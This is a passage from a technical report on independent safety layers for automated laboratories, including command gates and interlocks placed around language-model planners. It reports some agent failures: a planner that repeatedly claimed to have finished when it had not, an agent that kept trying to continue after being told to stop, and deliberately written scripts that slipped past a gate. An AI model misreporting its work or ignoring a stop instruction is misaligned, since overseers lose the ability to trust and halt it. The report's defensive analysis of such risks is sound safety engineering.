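A laboratory can also keep its software interlocks in the control program and back them up with separate protection. ICARUS, a neutrino detector at Fermilab near Chicago, holds several hundred tonnes of liquid argon in two containers. If the argon warms up, its pressure rises, and if it leaks, it can displace the oxygen in the building. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (Abd Alrahman, Abratenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the protections.

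The controllers that run the plant also run its software interlocks, which override any other command. A "full stop" shuts equipment down until someone acknowledges the stop, a "temporary stop" ends by itself when the condition clears, and a "start interlock" keeps equipment from starting. Expert users can disable these interlocks from the operator's screen. They can also replace a sensor's reading with a simulated value, which helps with testing but could hide a real danger if left in place by mistake.

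The main controllers are a pair with two processors that run the same program, and one takes over within milliseconds if the other fails. This protects against a broken processor, but both would repeat any mistake in the program. Fermilab therefore doesn't rely on them alone to prevent excess pressure:

| Pressure above atmospheric | Protection |
|---|---|
| 150 millibars | The control program opens two vent valves on each container |
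| 175 millibars | The control program opens a larger vent valve |
| 200 millibars | Pressure switches open the larger valve through a separate circuit |
| 320 millibars | Magnetic relief valves open |

The pressure switches work without the control program, but they use the same large valve, so both would fail if that valve jammed shut. The relief valves share nothing with the controllers. Each container has three, and any two can handle every expected rise in pressure. Fermilab does not expect them ever to open. Engineers tested the containers at 350 millibars.

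A separate safety PLC responds to leaks. Six sensors measure the oxygen in the building. At 19.5% oxygen, the PLC runs the ventilation fans at full speed and sounds the alarm, and at 18% it shuts off the argon supplies and pumps. The PLC is not fully separate from the control system, because they share some of the vacuum sensors that detect leaking pipes. If a shared sensor fails, both may miss the leak, although the oxygen sensors should still detect the escaping gas.

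The fans test themselves every 24 hours and raise an alarm if they can't reach full capacity. A fault that this test can detect therefore stays hidden for at most a day, compared with up to a year if staff tested the fans annually. By the earlier formula for failures on demand, daily testing makes such a fault 365 times less likely, on average, to be present when a fan is needed.

Fermilab also calculated the risk of death from a lack of oxygen, at 5.76 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or about one death in 2,000 years. This was low enough for its lowest hazard class, but Fermilab assigned the areas below ground to a stricter class. Only trained staff may enter them, and they may not go in alone. These precautions would still help if Fermilab's figure was wrong, whereas AECL used its low figures to argue that an overdose was impossible.

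### What is known about ordinary practice

Most automated laboratories have far less money and fewer engineers than Fermilab. Canty, Bennett and colleagues drew on a workshop at North Carolina State University to write *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, and published a later version in 2025 as *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*. They report that few manufacturers readily provide programming interfaces for their instruments, and that many of those interfaces are poorly documented. Research groups therefore write their own control software, often repeating one another's work. Grants mostly pay for scientific results rather than software maintenance, and academic groups have high turnover.

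This affects safety, although Canty and colleagues are mainly concerned with access and reliable data. A temperature check in a home-made driver may stay in use long after the student who wrote it has left, when perhaps nobody knows which experiments it was meant for. Canty and colleagues also found no agreed standards for studies that test whether a platform's results can be trusted. They add that small laboratories may struggle to afford the engineering controls that certification requires.

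Caution may partly explain the lack of reported injuries. Canty and colleagues say that current self-driving laboratories are either limited by their hardware and software or used conservatively to reduce risk. That protection will weaken as the laboratories attempt more. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) argues that safety must become central as they take on more kinds of chemistry, because accidents could range from near misses to catastrophic failures. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a 2025 review, recommends assessing the risks before these laboratories become widespread, so that the results can guide the choice of safeguards.

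Nobody appears to have inspected a sample of automated laboratories to see how many have an independent safety layer. When Wattoo and colleagues published RABIT in 2024, they knew of no earlier work on the safety or security of self-driving laboratories, so the methods for such an inspection are new.

The table applies the five tests of independence to the systems in this section. "Controller" means whatever normally runs the equipment, such as a script, an oven's electronics or the laser's control unit.

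| System | Own sensor | Own logic | Own means of shutting off | Safe without the controller | Limits and reset out of the controller's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKA plate's safety circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes, a relay | Yes | Yes, unless a computer switches the plate's socket |
| BINDER oven's limit in Offset mode | Unclear | Unclear, its settings share the oven's touchscreen | Unclear | Unclear | No, the limit follows the target |
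| Memmert oven's mechanical limiter | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Limit yes, reset unclear |
| RABIT | No, it relies on the instruments' reports | No, it works through the experiment's script | No, it can only withhold commands | No | No, the rules are in editable files |
| Laser shutter interlock | Yes | Yes | No, it uses the laser's serial link and shutter | No, the laser must respond to the command | Yes, reset needs a button on the box |
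| Berkeley Lab's protection box | Yes, if users fit separate sensors | Yes | Yes, if users wire it to cut the power directly | Unclear | Partly, authorised users can change limits by software |
| ICARUS software interlocks | No | No | No | No | No, experts can disable them on screen |
| ICARUS pressure switches | Yes | Yes | Partly, they share a vent valve | Probably | Probably |
| ICARUS relief valves | Yes | Yes, they need no program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

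## What changes when an AI system plans the experiments?

A cut-out set to 120 °C trips at that temperature whether a chemist, a fixed script or a language model overheated the flask. An AI planner is another fallible controller, so the five tests of independence apply to it unchanged. But a planner changes which commands reach the instruments, how often they arrive and whether anyone is watching. Several groups connected language models to real equipment in 2026, and their reports show where these differences matter.

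### New demands on the same protection

Whoever writes a fixed script knows every command in it. An AI planner can combine valid commands in ways that nobody has tried, so rules drawn from past experience, like most of RABIT's, may not cover those combinations. Some planners also write new code for each experiment, and that code runs before anyone has read it. Planners can work all night with nobody at the console. When a command fails, they may send it again, which can have the same effect as pressing "proceed" on the Therac-25.

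These differences can raise the accident rate even if the safety layer stays the same. In the earlier formula, the accident rate is proportional to L, the number of dangerous control failures a year, so doubling L halves the average time between accidents. A different IEC 61508 rating applies above one demand a year, so a laboratory that bought its safety layer for rare demands may have to reassess it. The experiments reported in 2026 were too short to estimate L for an AI planner.

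### Checking new code before it runs

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes its own scripts. The experiment, at Duke University, holds a calcium ion and a molecular ion in an electric trap and manipulates them with lasers. The planner, based on the language model Claude Opus 4.8, received short requests such as "Use the 729 nm laser to cool the ion's axial motion." It built a working set of calibration routines, with some advice from the operator.

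A command gate stands between the planner and the equipment. A request passes only if it carries an authorisation token that matches its exact contents. For most scripts, the gate decides automatically:

1. A code checker looks for forbidden instructions, such as those that would let the script control the computer it runs on.
2. A simulator runs the script with software models in place of the devices, and lists every operation the script would perform.
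3. The gate compares each operation with the limits that an operator has set for that device, such as a maximum voltage.
4. If every operation is within its limits, the gate issues a token that works once. If any operation exceeds a limit, it blocks the script. If the simulator cannot reach a verdict, a person decides.

No language model is involved in this decision, so the same script always gets the same result under the same limits. The gate checks only whether the equipment stays within its limits, so a script for a meaningless experiment can pass.

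The team tested the gate on a second experiment at the University of Maryland, using the live control hardware but no trapped ions. The gate approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts. If future scripts resemble these, it probably refuses fewer than 0.5% of legitimate ones. A rate that low gives people little reason to bypass the gate, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous scripts the gate would miss. In the same tests, the gate blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit. Some scripts that the team wrote to evade the gate got through, so it is better suited to catching honest mistakes than to stopping deliberate misuse.

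The simulator has a blind spot even for honest mistakes. It cannot know what a real measurement will show, so its model of the photon counter always returns zero. If a script depends on the count, the simulator follows only one branch:

```
count the photons
if the count is 0:    keep the laser power      (simulated)
otherwise:            raise the laser power     (not simulated)
```

The gate therefore rejects scripts in which it detects such a branch. Simulating every branch would be impractical, because a script with 20 yes-or-no measurements has more than a million possible paths. The restriction had little effect on the Duke team, because its calibration scripts fix all their operations before taking a measurement. It would be a bigger problem in a chemistry laboratory, where a script often has to read a temperature and adjust a heater in response.

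The gate also depends on how well people maintain its list of limits. To save time, it stores approvals and does not simulate identical scripts again. If an operator tightens a limit, a script approved under the old limit can still run until the operator cancels the stored approval. It is also unclear whether the gate blocks scripts that use devices without limits. Wang and colleagues write in their description of the design that it does, but in their summary of the tests they write that it lets these devices through. A laboratory that adopts the gate should check this on its own equipment.

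PUDA's command gate accepts only known commands with values in allowed ranges, so nobody has to judge new code during an experiment. The planner chooses from commands that engineers have already reviewed, and it cannot rewrite the code behind them while an experiment is running. An AI system may help improve that code between experiments, but the new version needs a review before a planner can use it.

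Each PUDA command does one clearly defined thing, so it is easy to check. But a series of permitted commands can still be dangerous, for example if a robot arm takes a hot flask of solvent out of an oven and a pump then adds a reagent. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that PUDA does not guarantee that every command is safe, and they rely on range checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval for safety.

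### What a gate refuses in practice

Few reports count how often automatic checks refuse an AI agent's requests on a real instrument. Liu and colleagues give such a count for the agent in Toronto, whose cap of 20 injections a researcher raised outside the approval procedure. The researcher told the agent to measure all 28 samples on a plate with a chemical analyser, and the agent chose the order and which measurements to repeat. It made 465 tool calls, or requests to other software, and automatic checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

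| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Program that runs the agent |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 | Program that runs the agent |
| The measurement campaign already existed | 2 | Program that runs the agent |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 | Program that runs the agent |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Service on the instrument's computer |
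| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Service on the instrument's computer |

All 12 refusals occurred in the first 52 minutes, while the researcher was setting up the campaign. Each came with an explanation, and the agent adjusted. For example, it tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled this, was refused, and then posted the request in a shared workspace for the researcher to review.

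The refusals prevented wasted injections and conflicts over the instrument. None concerned a physical hazard, and the agent never tried to use an unapproved method. The count therefore shows that the gate handles ordinary confusion well, but not how it would handle a dangerous command. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a separate chemical-safety assessment before a person approves the campaign.

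Where the checks run also matters. The three refusals on the instrument's computer came from software that would keep running if the agent's program failed. The other nine came from the agent's own program, so the same fault could produce a bad request and disable the check meant to catch it.

### When nobody is at the machine

At one point in the Toronto campaign, the researcher sent no message for 8 hours and 27 minutes. The agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results in that time. Working this long without human input is much of the appeal of a self-driving laboratory, but it also removes the person who might notice a smell, a noise or a missing flame.

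The workspace had an emergency stop, but nobody used it during the campaign, so its performance on the real instrument is unknown. It is designed to block new requests and keep the agent from resuming, but not to interrupt an injection already running. That is probably acceptable for an analyser that finishes each run within minutes, but on a heating plate this kind of stop would leave the heater on.

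A machine in Zhejiang, China, shows what a person at the equipment can contribute. It coats surfaces by sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a block of material and they settle as a thin film. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, had a language model write the machine's recipes for a mirror with 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers. Three problems got past the software checks:

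- In the first run, the power supplies delivered no voltage, but the agent saw an old reading and could not tell that there was no plasma. A person saw that the plasma was missing and ordered the agent to stop.
- In the next run, the machine completed a full recipe with nothing in its sample holder, because it had no sensor for the sample.
- Before these runs, the lead author had found that the machine's configuration file labelled the argon valve as nitrogen and the nitrogen valve as argon. Recipes that were correct according to the file would have opened the wrong valve.

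The swapped labels are an example of a shared requirement causing a common-cause failure. The planner, the simulator and the checks all relied on the same file, so their agreement did not show that the labels were correct. Argon and nitrogen are fairly harmless apart from the risk of suffocation, but the same mistake with hydrogen could have been much more serious.

The machine's interlocks run in its control application and apply equally to commands from the agent and from a person at the control panel. The agent cannot bypass them through its interface. The agent's access key let it write, start and stop recipes, but not command individual devices directly. These restrictions on the planner are sensible, but the interlocks share a program with the controls, so they fail the test of having their own logic. The vacuum system is better separated because a different controller runs it, although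 the application can read its state.

Penkov and colleagues did not test whether anyone could deliberately defeat this protection. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, so the paper's favourable findings call for caution. But the paper also lists 16 defects, many in the company's own products, and these admissions are more credible because they run against his interest.

### Automatic retries

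After each run of the sputtering machine, the first command to set the gas pressure had no effect and had to be sent again. This paused five recipe runs in a row. Each time, the agent read the log and the machine's status, retried, and continued without asking anyone.

The agent was right every time, and Penkov and colleagues count this among its successes. But the Therac-25's operators also came to believe, after a long series of harmless pauses, that they could safely press "proceed". The agent read the log first, which the operators could not do, but a log helps only if its readings are correct, and this machine had already shown the agent an old voltage. The machine's designers had also not defined a safe state for such pauses, so no valve closed and the gas kept flowing while the machine waited.

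Successful retries also make it easy to leave a fault unfixed. The pressure fault was still there when the experiments ended. A planner that clears every pause by itself can hide a fault because the work continues, much as the Therac-20's working interlocks hid a software fault by keeping the machine safe.

The Toronto gate blocks repeated identical calls, which prevents the simplest kind of loop. This check doesn't help when a planner changes its request a little each time, as planners often do when a gate returns an explanation. Suppose a gate misses 5% of dangerous requests, and a planner sends ten versions of a dangerous request. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real chance could be much lower, because a gate with a fixed temperature limit will block every version that exceeds it. Still, a gate's error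 rate for single requests can understate the risk from a planner that keeps revising its requests.

Some evidence suggests that planners persist too long. At Duke, the planner kept refining methods that had stopped improving the results, and repeatedly reported that it had finished when it had not. When Wang and colleagues later gave the model the same problems separately, it solved them. They suggest that the long record of earlier attempts kept it using the same approach, but they base this on a single campaign.

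Lost replies create a different problem. If a computer tells a pump to add 5 ml and the connection fails, the command may or may not have reached the pump. Sending it again may add 10 ml in total. A command to heat to 80 °C is safer to repeat, because the target stays the same. After a lost connection, the software that links the agent to the sputtering machine never repeats a command that changes the machine's state, because repeating one could, for example, toggle a valve twice. It repeats only requests to read data, and leaves the agent to find out what happened.

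In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend checking with the system that carries out commands before resubmitting one, because the equipment may have accepted the command even if no reply arrived. They also warn against reporting a cancellation as complete before confirming it. The sputtering machine needed such confirmation because its shutdown took about 30 seconds and finished long after the stop command had returned, and an open dialog box could stall it until a person closed the box.

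### Correcting a command instead of refusing it

A gate that can only accept or refuse commands is awkward for heating and movement, where a command may be only slightly too strong. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) proposes using control barrier functions, a method from control theory that adjusts such commands.

The designer first chooses a function h(x), where x is the state of the equipment, including its temperatures, pressures and positions. The safe set is every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. For a flask whose temperature T must not exceed 120 °C, h could be 120 − T. It is then 20 at 100 °C and zero at 120 °C, the edge of the safe set.

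The method then limits how fast h may fall. In its simplest form, the rule is:

```
rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h
```

The designer chooses the constant γ, which must be positive. The closer the flask is to its limit, the more slowly it may heat up. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the rule gives these limits:

| Temperature | h | Fastest permitted heating |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 60 | 6 degrees a minute |
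| 100 °C | 20 | 2 degrees a minute |
| 115 °C | 5 | 0.5 degrees a minute |
| 120 °C | 0 | None |

A filter between the planner and the heater applies the rule. It uses a model of the equipment to predict how each heater setting, u, would change the temperature. It then chooses the permitted setting closest to the one the planner requested:

```
choose u to minimise  (u − planner's setting)²
subject to            rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h
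```

If the planner's setting satisfies the rule, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the flask is at 100 °C and the planner requests enough power to heat it by 5 degrees a minute, the filter reduces the power until the rate is 2 degrees a minute. When there are several limits, such as temperature and pressure, the setting must satisfy all of them. If the equipment starts in the safe set and the assumptions hold, it provably never leaves that set.

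The proof holds only if the sensor readings are correct. If the flask is at 118 °C but the probe has slipped out and reads 24 °C, the filter calculates h as 96 and allows heating of up to 9.6 °C a minute, when the limit should be 0.2 °C a minute.

The model must also be correct. Suppose the probe works, but a reaction in the flask adds 3 °C a minute that the model doesn't include. If the flask is at 118 °C and the planner keeps requesting more heat, the temperature will pass 120 °C in about 40 seconds, even though the filter keeps reducing the power. The equipment must also be able to carry out the correction. A heating plate cannot cool a flask, and one with a shorted triac heats at full power whatever level the filter sets.

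Zhang and colleagues recommend running the filter on dedicated hardware with verified software, which would give the filter its own logic. To be fully independent, it would also need its own sensor and means of shutting off the power. A separate cut-out would protect against the slipped probe and the shorted triac without needing a model of the flask, but it could not adjust a command to keep an experiment running.

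The proof also assumes that the filter observes and adjusts the equipment continuously, but a planner sends separate commands. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a procedure for each command. The system records the request, reserves the equipment and reads its state, simulates the result, tests it against the limits, carries out the command and confirms the outcome. In one example, a planner sends a command to add all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would reach 300 °C, so the system rejects the command, and the planner sends a new one to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. This check depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and a model of a new reaction may well leave out the side reaction that makes it dangerous.

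The simulation, the limit check and the filter may all use the same temperature reading, in which case one bad sensor can cause errors in all three. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that no single failure can cause physical harm without passing through several independent layers.

### A planner above interlocks it cannot change

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language-model agents as planners in a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone. When a pump, valve or sensor fails, the agents try to keep the plant running, for example by starting a spare pump or changing a target. They cannot change the trip limits of the plant's 11 simulated interlocks or override the interlocks' commands.

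The interlocks read the plant's true state, not the readings that the controller receives. The reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, and its first pressure interlock trips at 4.0 bar. In one simulated fault, the controller's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. As the controller tries to bring the reading back to 3.0 bar, it lets the true pressure rise towards 4.2 bar. The interlock trips at 4.0 bar, stopping the heating and opening the vents. An interlock that shared the controller's sensor would read at most 3.0 bar and never trip.

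A real interlock can't read the true state and has to rely on a sensor, which can also fail, so the simulation shows the best that a separate sensor could achieve. The simulation is more realistic about valves. If a fault has reduced the hydrogen vent valve to a fifth of its capacity, a command from the interlock to open it fully won't release any more gas.

The planners made the plant's protective shutdowns less frequent. Without the planners, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With checks on the agents' proposals, three of the four language models reduced this to between 5 and 8. An AI planner can therefore reduce demands on a safety layer as well as increase them. But these results come from a simulation that paused while the agents were deciding. In a real plant, the pressure would keep rising during those seconds or minutes.

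### Would a safer model make the checks unnecessary?

Laboratories might need fewer checks if planners reliably recognised hazards. LabSafety Bench tests how well language models identify hazards, evaluate procedures and choose responses to emergencies in laboratory scenarios. Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that models often miss dangerous situations and that laboratories therefore need protection in the system around the model. They give no scores and name no models when discussing the benchmark, so their discussion is weak evidence about the planners that laboratories use now. New models appear every few months, and a result for one may not apply to the next.

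Even a perfect score on the benchmark would leave most of the dangers described here, because it tests what a model knows about laboratory safety, and knowledge cannot correct a false reading or repair a broken switch. Penkov and colleagues attribute their 16 defects to things such as the control software, the machine's configuration, the instructions people had written and the link to the agent, and none to the agent itself.

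The agent did make poor decisions, which the paper lists separately. For example, it was instructed to stop if the machine rejected a recipe because the machine was under local control. When this happened, the agent kept checking whether it could continue, until another AI session supervising it shut it down. An instruction in a prompt can make a mistake less likely, but it doesn't prevent the action.

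Using a second language model to check the planner has a similar weakness. In the simulated acetone plant, the smallest of the four models, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 plant stops in 20 scenarios when nothing checked its proposals, 7 when fixed rules checked them, and 15 when a language model judged them. The difference between 13 and 15 may be chance, but the judge clearly didn't help as the fixed rules did. All four models were small by the standards of 2026, and a stronger judge might do better. It could still miss the same problems the planner misses, as separately written programs often share faults.

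### How far should a laboratory trust the gate?

Some designs rely mainly on a gate in the control software, and the sputtering machine comes closest to this among the systems described here. A gate can block a bad command before the equipment carries it out, whereas a cut-out acts only once the temperature is already too high. If the worst likely outcome is a ruined mirror, a well-tested gate may be all a laboratory needs.

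The case for a gate alone is much weaker where people could get hurt. The Duke and Toronto tests show that gates can stop mistaken commands with few false refusals, but not what happens when the command is right and the equipment is faulty. Once a gate has approved a command to heat to 80 °C, it has no further control over the heater.

Du and colleagues at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago, take a stricter view. They treat the planner as a "fallible operator", not a safety controller. They don't count the instructions given to the planner as a safety boundary, because it may misinterpret them. Every action must pass controls that work regardless of how the planner behaves, and the facility's existing machine protection and the operator's override take precedence.

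A safety limit can be independent of the AI model but still depend on the control software. A speed limit in the code that drives a motor will stop a planner from setting a dangerous speed, but it fails if that code fails. Du and colleagues accept such limits where a facility cannot put them in the device itself or in its basic control layer. A separate machine protection system covers the remaining faults. Many small laboratories have no such system beneath their scripts, so if they copy only the software limits, they get the weaker of the two protections.

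A third approach is to keep the most hazardous hardware out of the planner's reach. The Duke team does this in two ways. Its gate rejects any script that operates the valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has a separate power supply, and the planner has no interface to it. The second method is stronger because it doesn't depend on the gate working or being configured correctly.

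If the planner isn't allowed to control the oven, a person has to reload the trap whenever it loses its ions. This would defeat the purpose of automation for a step that happens many times a night. The restriction also protects the oven only from the planner. The oven will still overheat if its power supply sticks on, so it needs its own cut-out.

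## How can a laboratory keep its safety functions out of the planner's reach?

A laboratory can let a planner run a hazardous experiment if the planner cannot control the devices that prevent injuries. Suppose a planner runs a one-litre glass reactor in a fume hood. A metal block heats the vessel, a motor stirs it, and a condenser returns the vapour as liquid. A pump draws from a bottle of toluene, the solvent for the reactions, or a bottle of acetone, which is used to rinse the vessel between runs. The planner chooses the stirring speed, what the pump adds and when, and a temperature of up to 80 °C. Each run uses 300 g of toluene, which is flammable and boils at about 111 °C. At full power, the block warms the vessel by 5 °C a minute.

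### Hazards and guards

The design starts with a hazard analysis. *Automated Shut‐down Systems* recommends adding a shut-down wherever the analysis shows more risk than the organisation accepts, then examining how that shut-down can fail.

| Hazard | Main guard | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pump overfills the vessel | Physical limit: small supply bottles | Nothing has to detect the fault |
| Pressure builds up | Physical limit: an open vent above the condenser | Nothing has to detect the fault |
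| The heater overheats the toluene | Hardwired cut-out | One sensor and one limit cover every cause |
| The fume hood stops drawing air | Hardwired interlock: an airflow switch cuts off the heater and pump | One switch can detect it |
| Acetone enters a hot vessel | Hardwired interlock: a thermostat keeps the acetone valve shut | One switch can detect it |
| Unreacted reagent builds up | Safety PLC | The logic must compare two temperatures over time |
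| Incompatible reagents meet | A person, backed by a command gate | No simple sensor detects it in time |
| The planner chooses a useless but harmless setting | Command gate | The worst outcome is a spoiled sample |

Physical limits come first because they need no sensor, logic or power. If each bottle holds 400 ml, the pump can empty both into the vessel without overfilling it, but somebody has to refill the toluene for every run. A laboratory that wants to run all night could instead use a five-litre drum and fit the vessel with an overflow pipe leading to a waste container that can hold the drum's full contents.

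The command gate should run on a separate computer. Du and colleagues recommend a dedicated gateway between the AI agent's computer and the control system. The gateway lets the agent read data but write only to the channels that a task needs, and no change to the agent's code can lift this restriction. For the reactor, those channels are the target temperature, the stirring speed, the volume to pump and the choice of bottle. The gateway can also limit how fast commands arrive.

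### Layer of protection analysis: is one cut-out enough?

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates whether a hazard has enough protection. An analyst estimates how often something starts an accident, multiplies that frequency by the chance that each independent protection fails, and compares the result with a target. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training* gives example targets of one severe injury in 10,000 years and one death in 100,000 years.

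Overheating could start a solvent fire that severely burns someone at the hood. The course assumes that a control loop fails once in ten years, so the protection has to reduce the risk 1,000-fold. Several apparent protections count for nothing under its rules:

- The temperature limit in the control program relies on the same probe and heater switch as the loop that failed.
- The command gate has already approved a target of 80 °C when the heater switch fails.
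- A person responding to an alarm counts only if someone is always there to notice it, has a procedure to follow and has about 20 minutes to act. At full power, the reactor heats from 80 to 110 °C in six minutes.
- Training and preventive maintenance are not protection layers.

Sites differ on the last rule. Ji and colleagues list training and qualification plans, along with trapped keys and stop buttons, as the basis for the layers credited in the analysis of the FLARE plasma experiment.

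A separate cut-out that fails on one demand in 100 reduces the rate to one fire in 1,000 years. If people are near the hood for a tenth of the heating time, this gives one injury in 10,000 years, which just meets the target.

| What starts the accident | Times a year | Gate fails | Cut-out fails | Someone is near | Injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature control fails | 0.1 | No credit | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
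| Planner requests a dangerous temperature | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

The gate counts as protection against the planner's mistakes because it works independently of the planner. But Purdue's figure of one mistake a year is for a person who has a daily opportunity to make one, and nobody has measured the rate for an AI planner. If the planner made ten dangerous requests a year, the reactor would miss the target by a factor of ten unless the gate improved. Each row of the table meets the target on its own, but the two together give one injury in 5,000 years.

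AIChE allows the calculation to include a factor for people's presence only if the target counts injuries rather than fires. The factor may understate the risk here, because people tend to approach equipment that smells wrong. AIChE also warns against reducing the failure rate for hidden faults to reflect idle time, such as dividing it by five when a laboratory heats the reactor one week in five. A probe that starts to read low during an idle month will still read low when the next run begins.

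Finally, the cut-out will fail on only one demand in 100 if somebody tests it often enough. If its sensor, limiter and contactor together develop a hidden dangerous fault once in ten years, the earlier formula for failures on demand gives a test interval of about ten weeks.

### STPA: an accident in which nothing breaks

LOPA needs a known event to start from, but some accidents result from ordinary commands in a bad combination. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), based on Leveson's theory of accidents, looks for these combinations. John Thomas describes its four steps in the *STPA Handbook*. For the acetone rinse, they work as follows:

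1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injury, and the hazard is "the reactor releases solvent vapour into the hood". A hazard describes the state of the whole system, without naming a broken part. Inverting it gives a constraint: the reactor must keep solvent vapour inside the vessel and condenser.
2. Draw the control structure. The planner sends commands through the gate to the control program, which operates the pump, valves and heater. The temperature probe reports back.
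3. Find the dangerous commands. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a command can be dangerous, which the table below applies to "pump acetone".
4. Work out how each could happen.

| Problem with the command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The planner doesn't send it when needed | Residue stays in the vessel and reacts in the next run |
| The planner sends it when it is dangerous | Acetone enters a vessel above 56 °C, its boiling point, and boils out |
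| It comes too early or too late | Acetone mixes with a reaction that has not drained |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump keeps running after the rinse is complete |

Each finding names the controller, the command and the circumstances, as in an example from *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023). Here, a finding would read "The planner provides the acetone command while the vessel is above 50 °C."

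The gate could easily let acetone run onto hot glass. Once the vessel has drained, the probe hangs in air, which cools faster than the glass and the heating block. The probe correctly reports 40 °C, and the gate approves the rinse while the glass is at 75 °C. Another command could also reheat the vessel while the rinse command waits in a queue. No part has failed in either case, so a list of component failures would include neither.

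The remedy is a spring-closed valve in the acetone line. A thermostat on the heating block lets power reach the valve only below 45 °C. While the block is hotter than that, the valve stays shut whatever command the pump receives, which adds a short wait between runs.

The handbook says its theory omits no causes of accidents, but a team using it can still overlook one. STPA also doesn't show how reliable the valve has to be. It therefore makes sense to use STPA to find the hazards and LOPA to decide how much protection the serious ones need, while treating LOPA's numbers as rough.

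### Setting the over-temperature trip

The laboratory takes 110 °C, just below toluene's boiling point, as the temperature at which harm begins. When the cut-out switches off the power, heat stored in the block warms the vessel by up to another 8 degrees. The safety sensor also lags behind the vessel by 3 degrees at full heating power. The trip setting must allow for both:

```
110 °C    harm begins
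 −  8     rise after the power is cut
 −  3     sensor lag
=  99 °C  highest possible trip setting
```

A setting of 99 °C works only if the instruments are exact. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012) describes how a nuclear company allows for errors. Errors that always act in the same direction are added together, as the 8 and 3 degrees are. Independent random errors are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the sensor can be wrong by 1.5 degrees and the limiter by 2, the combined error is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 degrees, which lowers the highest setting to 96.5 °C. The laboratory might choose 95 °C, which is still 15 degrees above the planner's highest target.

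The cut-out must also act quickly enough. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, discusses a common rule that a safety function should respond within half the time between the trip point and harm. To allow for the stored heat, the power must be off before the vessel reaches 102 °C. At 5 degrees a minute, the vessel takes 84 seconds to heat from 95 °C to 102 °C, so the rule allows 42 seconds. The sensor's lag of 3 degrees takes up 36 seconds and the contactor adds a fraction of a second, so the design meets the rule. With a trip at 99 °C, the vessel would reach 102 °C in 36 seconds, and the sensor's lag would use all of that time.

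Dearden explains the margin as an allowance for ageing, because deposits slow sensors and valves begin to stick. If deposits doubled the lag in this reactor, the vessel would peak at about 109 °C even with the trip at 95 °C, and a small instrument error could take it past 110 °C.

The laboratory has to measure the 8 and 3 degrees on its own equipment. Silicone oil is a better test liquid than water because water needs more than twice as much heat per millilitre to warm by a degree, which would make the rise look too small.

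*Two Hot Plate Incidents* (University of Chicago, 2021) describes one such error of about 60 °C, from August 2017. Researchers heated four vials in a sand bath and put the temperature probe in a separate vial of oil. When the oil reached its target of 80 °C, the sand was at around 140 °C. The sand's stored heat then passed into the reaction vials and blew off their rubber seals. If someone replaced the reactor's metal block with a sand bath, a trip at 95 °C might come far too late.

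### A separate sensor and contactor

Another incident in Chicago, a month earlier, shows why the trip needs its own sensor. Two identical hot plates stood side by side, and a researcher put the wrong plate's probe in an oil bath. The bath passed its target of 120 °C, a pressure vessel burst and the vapour caught fire. A limit that used the heating plate's own probe would not have tripped, because that probe wasn't in the bath. A second loose probe could get mixed up too, so the reactor's safety sensor should be screwed into the vessel's holder, where nobody moves it between runs.

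The trip needs its own contactor because the heater's switch can get stuck in the on position. NDSU's *Safety Flash* (2022) lists several hot plates whose heating elements stay connected when set to "off", and one that reached 300 degrees within a minute while switched off.

In the reactor, the contactor closes only while every safety switch allows it:

```
Contactor coil:  supply → limiter → airflow switch → stop button → coil

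Power:           supply → contactor → heater controller → heater
                 supply → contactor → pump
                 supply → stirrer, condenser cooling
```

A broken wire or a loss of power in the coil circuit opens the contactor. The limiter also opens the circuit if its sensor breaks. The limiter has no data link, and no computer controls the socket that powers it. The stirrer and condenser keep running after a trip.

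*Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008) points out that one fire can still disable both the control and protection equipment if they are close together. The limiter and contactor therefore belong outside the fume hood, away from spilled solvent.

Few costs have been published. The British laser shutter box cost about £75, but it had no contactor. Pickel and colleagues encourage laboratories to fit switched sockets in new glove boxes and fume hoods, but warn that refitting old ones used for radioactive or other hazardous materials could be prohibitively expensive. Adding a contactor is therefore probably cheapest while the equipment is being built.

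### Hazards that no simple sensor detects

If the pump can draw from a bottle of bleach and a bottle of acid, one wrong command releases chlorine gas. A gas sensor could sound an alarm, but only after the two have mixed.

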